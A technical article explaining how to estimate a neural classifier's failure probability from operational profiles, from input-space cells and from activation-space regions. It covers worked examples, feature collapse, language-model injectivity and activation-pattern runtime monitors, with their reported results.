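# Using regions of a neural network's activation space, instead of its input space, to assess reliability

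## How cells support a reliability estimate

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as a photograph of a road sign to "stop" or "one way". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Assessing a network's reliability means estimating how often it will give a wrong answer in use and stating how far the evidence supports that estimate. One method divides the possible inputs into small regions called cells, measures the error rate in each cell, and adds up the rates, giving more weight to the cells that users reach more often. This works when an input consists of two or three numbers, but a photograph consists of thousands, which creates too many cells to test. An alternative is to divide the space of the network's activations, the numbers it computes internally,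 but regions of that space can replace cells only if they support the reliability estimate in the same way.

### Operational profile and failure probability

Two people can run the same program and see it fail at different rates, because one of them keeps meeting the inputs that trigger a fault and the other hardly ever does. For this reason Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, treats reliability as a property of a program together with its use. Software engineers describe the use by an operational profile: the probability distribution of the inputs a system will meet. The failure probability is the chance that the system mishandles the next input drawn from that profile. Write Op(x) for the probability that the next input is x, and let I(x) equal 1 if the system gets x wrong and 0 if it gets x right. Then the failure probability λ is a sum over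 all inputs,

λ = Σ I(x) · Op(x),

or an integral where inputs vary continuously. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) gives the same quantity a frequency reading, as the share of wrong responses in an endless sequence of random inputs. For classifiers a common name is "probability of misclassification per input". *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) uses "probability of failure per classification" and splits it into false positives and false negatives.

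The weighting by use matters more than the number of faults. Zhao illustrates this with a study of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure, on average, once in roughly 5,000 years of operation. Removing a hundred such faults lowers the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year, whereas removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years lowers it by 0.2. A language model's reliability also depends on how it is used. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) defines it as the probability of failure-free operation over a number of future tasks under a given profile. Zhao reports that in the paper's experiments, GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test set and 55.2% on another. If 90% of a user's questions resembled the first set and the rest resembled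 the second, about 13% of the answers would be wrong. With the opposite mix, about 41% would be wrong.

The simplest evidence about a failure probability is a run of tests without a failure. If the true probability is p, the chance that n independent tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives approximately 3/n. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, call this the "Rule of Three" and describe 3/n as a good approximation to an upper 95% confidence bound. So 3,000 failure-free tests support a failure probability below about one in a thousand, and a claim of one in a million needs three million. The tests must come from the operational profile, the system must stay the same, and someone must be able to tell a right answer from a wrong one. The tests must also be independent. A test set with near-duplicate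 images has fewer independent trials than files, and Zhao warns that dependence can leave 2,000 observations with far less information than 2,000 independent ones.

### Layers, activations and neurons

A neural network receives its input as a list of numbers, for example the brightness of each pixel, and passes the list through a series of layers. Each neuron in a layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights fixed during training, adds the products and a constant, and applies a simple function to the sum. The activation at an internal layer is the list of numbers that layer computes for a given input. The final layer of a classifier produces one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the network's answer.

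The most common simple function in the literature on verifying networks is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) defines as ReLU(z) = max(0, z). If a neuron's sum is positive, the neuron is on and outputs the sum. Otherwise it is off and outputs zero.

*Learning to Split* (2025) contains a small network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two neurons, ReLU(2x₁) and ReLU(x₁ − x₂). Its output is the second neuron's value minus the first's. For the input (0.5, 0.2), both neurons are on, the activation is (1.0, 0.3), and the output is −0.7. For (0.2, 0.6), the second neuron is off because x₁ − x₂ is −0.4, so the activation is (0.4, 0) and the output is −0.4. The output is −x₁ − x₂ whenever both neurons are on and −2x₁ whenever only the first is on. In a ReLU network of any size, the output is an affine function of the input (a weighted sum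 plus a constant) as long as the same neurons stay on, as *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) sets out in general form.

### The cell-based model, step by step

The 3/n bound does not use any knowledge about the inputs close to a tested one. But if a photograph shows a stop sign, so does every photograph that differs from it imperceptibly, so an assessor can test the network on those too without paying for new labels. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) builds a reliability model on this observation, and *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2022) extends it. Both papers illustrate the model with a challenge problem from Siemens Mobility. The inputs are points in a square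 with sides of length 1, and each point belongs to one of two classes, which can be pictured as red and green traffic lights. The task is to bound the probability that a trained network misclassifies the next point.

A cell is useful only if all the inputs in it have the same correct answer, so the assessor makes cells smaller than the gap between classes. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian et al., 2020) defines a data distribution as r-separated if any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart, where distance is the largest difference in any single coordinate. In MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the smallest distance between training images of different digits was 0.737 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, so any two such images differ by at least that much at some pixel. The smallest distance was 0.212 for CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs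 in ten classes. It was 0.094 for a set of photographed house numbers, after Yang and colleagues removed three of the 73,257 examples (a duplicate with conflicting labels and one very noisy picture).

These measurements were made on finite datasets, and Yang and colleagues note that they do not show how close the classes come in the underlying distribution. Some kinds of data also separate less well. *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* (2021) reports that eight of thirteen datasets were fully separated, but in the worst case only 68% of the examples were. Most of the poor separation occurred in data reduced to yes-or-no features, where examples with very similar features had different labels, so shrinking the cells helps little there.

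In the Siemens problem, the smallest distance between points of different classes was 0.004013. Zhao and colleagues chose square cells with slightly shorter sides of 0.004, which gives 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells.

The next quantity to estimate is Op_i, the probability that an operational input lands in cell i. With 62,500 cells and a limited dataset, counting the points in each cell would give zero for almost all of them. The paper instead uses kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump on every data point and averages the bumps into a density. The density at the cell's centre, multiplied by the cell's area of 0.000016, gives the estimate of Op_i. The data need no labels for this step, which makes them cheaper to collect, but they must represent future use. Training sets often don't represent it, because developers tend to balance the classes so that the network learns all of them.

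To estimate the error rate λ_i inside a cell, the assessor draws random points from the cell, runs the network on them, and calculates the share of wrong answers. An answer is wrong if it differs from the correct label, even if it matches the network's answer at the centre of the cell. Comparing answers only with the one at the centre would measure robustness, and a useless network that answers "dog" to every input is perfectly robust. Agreement with the correct label throughout a neighbourhood is called astuteness, and Yang and colleagues require every point in the neighbourhood to be right. Zhao and colleagues instead use the fraction of points that are right, so λ_i is one minus the cell's astuteness. They draw the points uniformly, assuming that only noise distinguishes inputs so close together. Formal verification could replace sampling, since a proof that covers part of a cell leaves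 only the rest in doubt.

If all the labelled points in a cell have the same label, the authors treat it as the correct label for the cell. If the labels differ, the cell crosses a class boundary despite the chosen size, and the authors set its error rate to 1. For the many cells that contain no data, they sample points from the cell and use the network's majority prediction as the correct label, assuming that the network does better than random guessing in any given cell.

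**Adding up.** The estimate is the sum of the cells' error rates weighted by their probabilities:

λ = Σ Op_i λ_i.

A cell that receives one input in a thousand and gets half of them wrong adds 0.0005 to the sum. A cell that receives one input in a million and gets them all wrong adds only 0.000001. Because each cell's share of inputs and error rate are both estimates, the authors also combine the variances of these estimates, treating them all as independent, to derive an upper confidence bound on the total. They concede that independence is hard to justify. It is particularly doubtful for the probabilities of neighbouring cells, because the density estimate uses the same data points for both.

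### What the two-dimensional example shows

For the Siemens problem, the model gave a failure probability of 0.0049, while the unweighted average of the cells' error rates was 0.0030. The model's figure is higher because the network errs mostly near the boundary between the classes, which runs near the middle of the square, where the profile also puts much of its probability. A robustness test that ignored how the network is used would have underestimated the failure probability by about two fifths.

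The network was wrong on 1.8% of its test set, more than three times the failure probability that the model estimated. Zhao and colleagues attribute the gap to the network's robustness, which their model takes into account but ordinary testing does not. However, they also assume that the dataset represents the operational profile. If it does, the test error is a direct estimate of the failure probability, so the two numbers should agree, apart from chance.

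The vote in empty cells is one likely source of the discrepancy. Suppose the network's boundary is slightly misplaced. Every input between it and the true boundary gets the wrong answer. In an empty cell that lies entirely in this area, the sampled predictions all agree, so they are counted as correct and the measured error rate is zero. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption is strong where the input space contains regions of very bad performance, and suggest paying for human labels there. The results on their two other synthetic problems are consistent with this explanation. With sparse data, the test error was 0.080 and the estimate was 0.0083, about a tenth as large. With dense data, which leaves fewer empty cells for the same area, the test error was 0.0079 and the estimate was 0.0052. The smoothing may also contribute, because the bumps in the Siemens example have a width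 parameter of 0.2, fifty times the side of a cell, and spread probability away from where it is concentrated.

The published confidence bound may be wrong. The paper reports a variance of 0.000004 and an upper 97.5% bound of 0.004899, but its formula adds 1.96 times the square root of the variance to the estimate, which would give about 0.0088. Leaving out the square root gives the printed bound, so either the variance column is mislabeled and holds standard deviations, or the bound is too low by nearly half.

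### Why images defeat the method

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of values in an input. Dong and colleagues give neighbourhoods for images a radius of 0.300 for MNIST and 0.100 for CIFAR-10, in line with the measured separations. Cells of that radius are 0.6 and 0.2 wide, so each pixel value needs two intervals for MNIST and five for CIFAR-10. An MNIST image has 784 pixel values, which gives 2⁷⁸⁴ cells, or about 10²³⁶. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072, which gives 5³⁰⁷² cells, or about 10²¹⁴⁷. Almost all of these cells will stay empty, because few combinations of pixel values look like anything a camera could record.

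Zhao and colleagues responded by dividing a smaller space, the latent space of a variational autoencoder. A variational autoencoder is a pair of networks, one of which compresses an image into a short list of numbers while the other reconstructs the image from that list. The latent space is the space of these lists, and it had 8 dimensions for MNIST and 16 for CIFAR-10. The autoencoder is separate from the classifier being assessed, and the classifier's own activations are another space that could be divided. They estimated the operational profile over the latent cells and evaluated only the most probable ones, 170,000 for MNIST and 23,000 for CIFAR-10. They sampled points from each of these cells, found the corresponding images, and measured how often the classifier erred in a small neighbourhood around each image. This took 0.43 seconds per cell for MNIST and 6.74 for CIFAR-10, or about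 20 and 43 hours of computing in total.

| Problem | Cells evaluated | Test error | Unweighted average over cells | Estimated failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens example | all 62,500 | 0.018 | 0.003 | 0.005 |
| Synthetic, sparse data | all 62,500 | 0.080 | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| Synthetic, dense data | all 250,000 | 0.008 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| MNIST | 170,000 most probable | 0.024 | 0.107 | 0.037 |
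| CIFAR-10 | 23,000 most probable | 0.085 | 0.238 | 0.234 |

For images, the estimates are higher than the test error, about one and a half times as high for MNIST and nearly three times for CIFAR-10, whereas in two dimensions they were lower. The authors attribute this to image classifiers' well-known weakness under small perturbations. That is plausible, but whether the higher estimates are more accurate depends on whether such perturbations occur in use. For example, a neighbourhood of radius 0.3 around a digit includes images in which every pixel's brightness has changed at random by up to three tenths of the full range, and a scanner may never produce such an image.

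Using the latent space does not reduce the number of cells to evaluate, because robustness by definition concerns the input space. According to a footnote in the paper, compression may only make the profile easier to learn. Each latent cell represents an enormous set of images, from which the assessor samples a few neighbourhoods. Zhao and colleagues propose continuing down the ranking until the evaluated cells hold, say, 99% of the operational probability, and assigning the remaining cells either the worst-case error rate of 1 or an average. The worst case would add 0.01 to the estimate, twice the total failure probability in the Siemens example. The average avoids this increase but assumes that the network does as well on rare inputs as on common ones.

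Dong and colleagues replaced the ranking with random selection. They placed one neighbourhood around the decoded image of each data point, gave it a weight w_i from the estimated profile, selected k of the neighbourhoods at random, and computed the weighted average Σ w_i λ_i / Σ w_i. The variance of this estimate gives a confidence bound, which the earlier image experiments lacked. For MNIST the bound was loose because a few neighbourhoods had much of the total weight. They applied the same procedure to object detectors for a simulated underwater vehicle and a physical ground robot, which shows that it runs at a realistic scale. However, the neighbourhoods surround only data already collected. The average leaves out inputs unlike any of these data, and using it means assuming that the collected neighbourhoods are a fair sample of all the others.

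*Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) surveys methods for estimating robustness as a probability. Of its fifteen entries, only the cell-based model combines a partition of the input space with an operational profile. Zhao considers it an open research question how to get from such estimates to a claim about a whole system.

### The four jobs of a cell

In the two-dimensional model each cell does four jobs.

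First, each cell must have a measurable probability, which is easier to achieve with large cells than with small ones. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), on systems that combine several language models, divides the possible tasks into a modest number of disjoint groups by features such as task type and difficulty, and estimates each group's probability from a log of use. If 300 of 1,000 logged tasks fall into a group, its probability can be estimated at about 0.3 without a density estimate, provided the log resembles future use.

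All inputs in a cell also share one correct answer, so a single label is enough to score thousands of tests. Coarser groups don't have this property. *CUBICS* (2026), a method for safety-relevant machine-learning components, divides operation by named conditions such as rain or no rain, high or low wind, and day or night, which together make eight situations. It assumes an approximately constant failure probability within each situation, but a rainy, windy night contains every kind of object that the component must recognise, so each test there needs its own label. Inputs that are close together don't necessarily share an answer either. Zhao cautions that a small distance between two inputs, or between their embeddings (the numerical representations that a model computes for them), is not enough to establish that they pose the same task.

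Third, the assessor can measure the cell's failure rate by sampling, or prove a limit on it. The rate can vary within a cell even when all its inputs share a correct answer. Zhao cites an experiment in which the accuracy of the language model LLaMA-2-13B varied by up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning, so testing one format provides little information about the failure rate for the whole task. Unless a proof covers every input in the cell, the assessor has to know how inputs are distributed within it and sample accordingly.

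Finally, the cells together cover all inputs. This is necessary for the probabilities Op_i to add up to 1 and for Σ Op_i λ_i to equal the system's failure probability. If the cells with a measured failure rate hold 95% of the operational probability, the true failure probability can exceed the weighted sum of those rates by as much as 0.05, however precisely the assessor has measured each rate.

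## What an activation region is and which inputs it groups together

If two photographs produce the same activation at some layer, and no connection bypasses that layer, every later layer computes the same numbers for both, so the network gives both the same answer. An activation region groups inputs that the network processes in the same or nearly the same way. Those inputs may still have different correct answers, and this causes most of the difficulty in assessing reliability.

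### From activations back to inputs

Choose a layer and let h(x) be the activation at that layer for the input x. Split the range of h, meaning all the activations that some input can produce, into sets A₁, …, A_m that do not overlap and leave nothing out. Each of these sets is an activation region. Its preimage is the set of inputs that h sends into it:

P_j = {x : h(x) ∈ A_j}.

Each input has exactly one activation, which lies in exactly one region, so each input belongs to exactly one preimage. The preimages therefore partition the input space, as cells do. But a cell is a small box, while a preimage can be very large or consist of several pieces far apart.

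The weighted sum carries over unchanged, with preimages in place of cells. If Op(P_j) is the operational probability of P_j and λ_j is the error rate within it, weighted by use, then

λ = Σ Op(P_j) λ_j

holds exactly, because it only adds up the probability of failure over cases that exclude each other. It holds for a badly trained network and for regions that someone drew at random. Covering all inputs, one of the four jobs of a cell, thus comes free. Estimating Op(P_j) is also easy when the regions are few: the assessor runs logged inputs through the network and counts.

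Researchers define the regions in several ways. An activation pattern groups all inputs that turn on the same neurons, and turn off the same neurons, within a chosen set. An interval box sets a lower and an upper limit for each neuron, such as the smallest and largest values that occurred in training. Clustering groups nearby training activations and assigns each new activation to the closest group. A grid divides each coordinate into intervals. A neighbourhood contains every activation within a chosen distance of a stored one. A probe, a small classifier trained on activations to recognise one labelled property, splits the space in two at its decision boundary.

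Boxes and neighbourhoods can overlap or leave gaps, and so can patterns that fix only some of the neurons. To get a true partition, the assessor must assign each overlap to one region and treat everything uncovered as one more region. This leftover region can be large. In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) made one pattern for each MNIST digit from the neurons that were in the same state for at least 99% of that digit's training images. They proved that no input can match the patterns of two digits, but by their counts 2,161 of the 10,000 test images match none.

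The latent cells that Zhao and colleagues used for MNIST and CIFAR-10 belong to the autoencoder, so they are not activation regions of the classifier. Retraining the classifier changes every activation region but leaves the latent cells unchanged. Unlike two images with the same activation, two images with the same latent code can get different answers from the classifier, because the code may omit a detail that the classifier uses.

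### A worked example on the unit square

Take the square with sides of length 1 from the Siemens problem, and a network whose first layer has two neurons:

n₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) and n₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂).

Each neuron switches between off and on at one diagonal of the square, so the two diagonals divide the square into four triangles of area 0.25, one for each activation pattern. Suppose the correct label is red where x₂ is at least 0.5 and green where x₂ is below 0.5.

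| n₁ | n₂ | Triangle | Activations | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | left | the single point (0, 0) | half red, half green |
| on | off | top | (n₁, 0) | red |
| off | on | bottom | (0, n₂) | green |
| on | on | right | a different point for every input | half red, half green |

In the left triangle neither sum is positive, so both neurons output zero. The inputs (0.1, 0.8) and (0.1, 0.2) have different correct labels, but both become (0, 0), so the network gives them the same label. Whichever colour it gives for (0, 0), it misclassifies half the triangle. If all points in the square are equally likely, these errors add 0.125 to the failure probability.

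Better training of the later layers can remove every error except this one. The rule "red if n₁ is at least n₂, otherwise green" is correct in the right triangle, because n₁ − n₂ equals 2x₂ − 1 there, and it is also correct in the top and bottom triangles. The best possible network on top of these two neurons therefore has a failure probability of exactly 0.125.

The left and right triangles are both mixed regions, since each contains inputs with different correct answers. The left one forces errors because the network's output is constant there. The right one does not, but an assessor who labelled one input there and scored all the others against that label would count half of a perfect network's answers in that region as wrong.

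Suppose the network gives one answer throughout a region P_j, and let q be the share of the region's operational probability that belongs to its most common correct label. The error rate in the region is then at least 1 − q, so the region adds at least Op(P_j)(1 − q) to the failure probability. This minimum depends on the operational profile. For example, if the left triangle received 1% of the inputs and 90% of those were red, it would add at least 0.001 to the failure probability. The network's answer is certain to be constant in a region if the region is a single activation or if someone has proved it constant there.

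### Why smaller regions may stay mixed

When the same square is divided into cells of side 0.004, the line x₂ = 0.5 runs between the 125th and 126th rows of cells, so every cell has one correct label. More generally, r-separation depends on how far apart the classes are in input space, for example how much photographs of stop signs differ from photographs of one-way signs, and not on any trained network. If the classes are separated, an assessor who finds mixed cells can make the cells smaller until none are mixed.

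Shrinking an activation region does not always leave it with one correct answer. In the example, even the single point (0, 0) is half red and half green. Whether a region has one correct answer depends on what the network has learned to distinguish. With the same inputs and labels, but with max(0, x₂ − 0.5) and max(0, 0.5 − x₂) as the two neurons, each pattern would contain a single colour, apart from the boundary line. The evidence therefore applies to one set of weights and has to be collected again after retraining. It also has to include correct labels from outside the network, because the network can give the same answer throughout a region and be right for only half of it.

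In practice, smaller regions do often help. Geng and colleagues varied the threshold for including a neuron in a digit's pattern. A lower threshold admits more neurons, which makes the pattern harder to match. Their counts for MNIST test images, added up over the ten digits, are:

| Threshold | Matches with the pattern's own digit | Matches with another digit |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9,749 | 208 |
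| 99% | 7,815 | 24 |
| 95% | 2,924 | 1 |
| 90% | 778 | 0 |

At the 100% threshold, one image can match several patterns. Some of the mixing may come from the labels. The paper's appendix shows test images that match another digit's pattern, and Geng and colleagues argue that a person would blame the label for these mismatches, not the network. The last row has no exceptions among its 778 matches, but these cover under 8% of the test set, and by the Rule of Three they only support a mixed share below about 0.4%.

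### Feature collapse and excessive invariance in image classifiers

The left triangle's counterpart in trained networks is feature collapse, in which a network maps clearly different inputs to the same or nearly the same activation. The usual worry is that the network will map unfamiliar inputs to activations at or near those of familiar ones.

van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, show it in two dimensions. They trained a network to separate two clouds of points and then fed it a grid of unrelated points. The network squeezed the whole grid onto a line, and one marked point from an empty part of the plane ended up among the training data. A second network, with a constraint that roughly preserves distances between inputs, kept the marked point apart.

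They also tested whether models trained on CIFAR-10 could recognise photographed house numbers as unfamiliar. They measured this by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen familiar one, so 0.5 is chance. One method scored 0.498 without the constraint and 0.959 with it, although its accuracy on CIFAR-10 differed little (93.6% without and 95.7% with). A classifier can thus be accurate on familiar images even when its activations contain almost no usable information about whether an image is unfamiliar. The two versions also used different network architectures, so the constraint may not explain the whole difference. A second method scored 0.876 without the constraint, so the severity of the collapse varies.

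Part of the cause is specific to these models, which place a Gaussian process, a type of statistical model, on top of the activations. Van Amersfoort and colleagues show that the training objective contains a term that improves as the activations line up. Ordinary classifiers can discard information for a more general reason. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues point out in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) that the standard training loss rewards a network for finding features that predict the label, but not for using more of them once a few suffice.

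To find out how much of the information in an image has no effect on a classifier's output, Jacobsen and colleagues built a classifier that can run backwards. Its last layer has as many numbers as the image. The first few are the class scores, and the rest don't affect the classification. The researchers combined the class scores from one image with the remaining numbers from another, then ran the network in reverse. The resulting image looked like the second image but had exactly the class scores of the first. This worked on MNIST and on ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes, where the network's error rate of 29.5% was close to that of common architectures. On an ordinary network, which cannot run backwards, a step-by-step search produced images with approximately matching scores.

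So the preimage of a single list of class scores can contain images of almost anything. But the researchers constructed these images, and a camera may never take one, in which case their operational probability and their contribution to the lower bound are both close to zero. House numbers are more realistic because a user can easily photograph one. A classifier with ten classes of animals and vehicles has no correct answer for a house number, so a region that contains both house numbers and trucks is mixed.

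Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, found that classifiers trained to give the same answer throughout a small neighbourhood of each image were more vulnerable than undefended ones to changes that alter the correct label but not the classifier's answer. Training for stable answers inside cells can therefore worsen the mixing of inputs with different correct labels elsewhere.

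If an unfamiliar image has the same activation as a familiar one, it also has the same distance to the centre of every class, and so the same estimated density. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) uses this fact to check a given set of unfamiliar images. It compares the estimated densities of familiar and unfamiliar activations, and if the two ranges do not overlap, no image in the unfamiliar set has the same activation as a familiar one. The check covers only the images in the sets being compared.

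### Different prompts, different hidden states

A theorem about language models seems to support the opposite conclusion. A language model splits its prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes an activation, called a hidden state, for each token at each layer. The model predicts the next token from the last token's hidden state in the final layer. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that different prompts almost surely produce different last-token states. A map is injective if no two inputs share an output.

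The proof treats the distance between two prompts' states as a function of the model's weights. The models consist of smooth operations that make this function real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it near every point. Such a function is zero either everywhere or only on a set of zero volume. Constructing weights for which the two states differ rules out the first case, so random initial weights give the two prompts different states with probability one. The vocabulary and prompt length are finite, so there are finitely many pairs of prompts, and the result holds for all of them at once. A step of gradient descent cannot map a region of positive volume into a set of zero volume, so training preserves this property.

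Experimental results support this. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two states closer than their threshold of one millionth. They then took the ten prompts with the closest states, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared more than 343 billion pairs per model. Again, no pair was closer than the threshold. They also recovered the exact text of 100 prompts from GPT-2 Small's hidden states at all token positions.

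The theorem does not extend to image classifiers with ReLU neurons. In the unit-square example, slightly different weights still leave a triangle in which both neurons are off, so (0.1, 0.8) and (0.1, 0.2) produce the same activations for a whole range of weights, not just for a set of zero volume. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) accordingly places ReLU networks outside the formal scope of the result. The restriction to prompts also matters, because the parts of a transformer, the architecture behind language models, are not injective on arbitrary lists of numbers (*Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, 2026).

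An injective model can still give wrong answers. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) extends the theorem from hidden states to the probabilities a model assigns to possible next tokens. Two prompts with different correct answers will then get slightly different probabilities, but the most probable token can be the same for both.

The main limitation for reliability assessment is that a region contains many activations. Two prompts can have different hidden states and still match the same pattern, fall into the same cluster or lie on the same side of a probe's boundary. Regions are useful because they group prompts; if every prompt had its own region, a test on one would provide no evidence about the next. But once prompts are grouped, the theorem no longer guarantees anything about what they have in common.

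Von Strauss's rounding experiment shows how this happens on a grid. He rounded each coordinate of the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to one of 16 levels. With 4,096 coordinates, this grid has about 10⁴⁹³² cells, far more than the pixel cells for CIFAR-10. Yet 1,713 pairs of prompts fell into the same cell, mostly in the deeper layers, while a grid of 256 levels produced no such pairs. The 16-level pairs probably arose partly because each layer had a single step size, set by its largest value, which can leave most coordinates in the few levels around zero. A grid can therefore be too fine to group most prompts and still put some different ones together, although the counts do not establish whether the prompts in a pair had different correct answers.

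Some prompts that need different answers also have almost the same state. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, prove that, if the influence of position fades with distance, repeating a sequence's last token changes the state by an amount that shrinks towards zero as the sequence gets longer. This is compatible with injectivity, which requires only that the two states differ. When Gemma 7B was asked how many ones a sequence contained, adding one digit to a sequence of about 50 changed the state by an amount near the limit of numerical precision. The two prompts have different correct counts, but any region of practical size that contains one state also contains the other. The states converged more slowly when the digits varied, and in a copying task, adding a comma after every third digit kept them apart.

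Conversely, some parts of activation space contain no prompts. Researchers sometimes steer a model by adding a vector to its hidden states. According to *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026), the resulting states almost surely match no prompt, so their preimage is empty. Regions made up only of such states have an operational probability of zero when the model runs normally. An assessor who counts them among the regions still to test will understate coverage.

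### Early and late layers

If two inputs have the same activation at one layer, they have the same activation at every later layer. The set of inputs that share an activation can therefore grow with depth but never shrink. The same is true of the unavoidable error, which favours early layers. In the unit-square example, this error is zero at the input and 0.125 after the first layer.

However, an assessor needs regions larger than a point, and in early layers nearness reflects superficial similarity. Two photographs of the same dog may be far apart there, while a dog and a cat against the same background are close. Later layers bring inputs of the same class together. At the end of the network, the simplest regions are the predicted classes, such as all inputs that the network classifies as "stop sign". The region's error rate is the share of these inputs whose correct label is something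 else, so assuming that the region has one correct answer would mean assuming that the network makes no mistakes.

In *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks*, Jimenez and Katzfuss (2025) choose an intermediate layer by measuring two quantities at each layer. The first is the ratio of the variation of activations within classes to their total variation. This ratio falls towards zero as the activations of each class shrink to a point, a process called neural collapse. The second is the accuracy of a rule that assigns each input to the class with the nearest average activation. They pick the layer where this rule is most accurate among those where the ratio is above 0.2. Uncertainty estimates from the chosen layer were as good as or better than those from methods that require retraining the network.

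Neural collapse differs from feature collapse. In neural collapse, all the dogs in the training set shrink to one point, which is an ideal region with one correct answer if nothing else lands there. In feature collapse, a mouse lands on the same point, so the region no longer has one correct answer. Jimenez and Katzfuss use neural collapse only as a warning sign of feature collapse. Both of their measurements come from the familiar classes, so neither can show where a mouse would land.

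For language models, the effect of depth is less clear. Nikolaou and colleagues found that the smallest distance between two prompts' states in Llama-3.1-8B rose from 0.001 in the first layer to 0.129 in the middle and 0.620 in the last. But the states also get longer with depth, and when von Strauss divided the separation by their average length, it stayed roughly flat. *TIDE* (2026) reports that in a one-billion-parameter Llama model, the states of sentences differing in one token stayed close through nearly all layers and separated only in the last few. Where the differing tokens were numbers, the states remained close even in the final layer, which matters for questions about a dose or a price, where the number alone may determine the correct answer.

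## Monitors that record activation patterns

A classifier's late layers bring inputs of the same class together, so an input that activates an unusual combination of neurons there may be one the network has not learned to handle. *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) describes a monitor based on this idea, which runs beside the network and raises an alarm on some inputs. The monitor keeps lists of the activation patterns that occurred in training. These patterns are the known regions, and any other pattern counts as new.

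### How the monitor works

After training the network, Cheng and colleagues run the training images through it once more and observe one layer near the output. Whenever the network classifies an image correctly, they add the layer's activation pattern to a list for that class. When the network later classifies a new image as, say, a 7, the monitor checks the list for sevens and raises an alarm if the new image's pattern is missing.

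Exact matching is very strict, because the layer monitored for MNIST has 40 neurons and therefore about 1.1 trillion possible patterns, while MNIST has 60,000 training images. The monitor therefore also accepts any pattern within a Hamming distance γ of a recorded one, meaning that at most γ neurons differ in state. With three neurons and the single recorded pattern 001, setting γ = 1 adds 101, 011 and 000. With 40 neurons, each recorded pattern adds up to 40 others at γ = 1 and a further 780 at γ = 2. Even at γ = 2, the ten lists together hold at most about 49 million patterns, under 0.005% of those possible.

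A binary decision diagram stores a list of recorded activation patterns compactly. Each node stands for one neuron and has two exits, one for on and one for off. Following the exits that match a pattern leads from the top node to an end node labeled "recorded" or "not recorded". Patterns with the same ending share nodes, and a neuron whose state makes no difference needs no node. A lookup takes at most one step per neuron, however long the list. The list is also simple to enlarge. The software lets one neuron at a time take either state, shown by a dash, which turns 001 into –01, 0–1 and 00–, and then merges the results. Doing this twice gives γ = 2, which accepts any pattern that differs from a recorded one in at most two neurons.

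The diagram can still outgrow the computer's memory. Cheng and colleagues put the practical limit at around 200 neurons. In wider layers they monitor only the neurons that most influence the class's score, as measured by the derivative of the score with respect to each neuron's output. For the last hidden layer, this derivative is usually the weight that connects the neuron to the class. The neurons they leave out can be in any state, so each recorded pattern covers a larger region.

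The limit can also be much lower. Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, ran out of memory on an 8-gigabyte computer while building a diagram for 84 neurons. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, describe a later design that avoids this problem by storing the patterns as plain arrays. A graphics processor then compares the new pattern with the stored ones in parallel.

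### Results for handwritten digits

The MNIST network misclassified 1.19% of the validation images. For each γ, Cheng and colleagues report the percentage of images that raised an alarm and the percentage of those that the network had misclassified. The other figures are calculated from these. At γ = 0, for example, 7.66% of images raised an alarm, and the network had misclassified 10.70% of those. The monitor therefore caught errors on 0.82% of all images, which is 69% of the network's errors. It missed errors on another 0.37% of all images. Dividing this by the 92.34% of images that the monitor accepted gives an error rate of 0.40% among accepted images.

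| γ | Images that raise an alarm | Alarms that are errors | Errors caught | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% | 69% | 0.40% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% | 37% | 0.77% |
| 2 | 0.60% | 31.66% | 16% | 1.01% |
| no monitor | – | – | – | 1.19% |

New patterns are clearly associated with errors. The monitor flagged 7.66% of images and caught nine times as many errors as random flagging at that rate would, but about nine in ten of its alarms were for correct answers. At γ = 2, the setting Cheng and colleagues highlight, it flags only 0.6% of images, and almost a third of its alarms are for errors. That makes the alarms tolerable, but the monitor is still a weak safeguard because it misses five in six errors and lowers the error rate among accepted images only from 1.19% to 1.01%.

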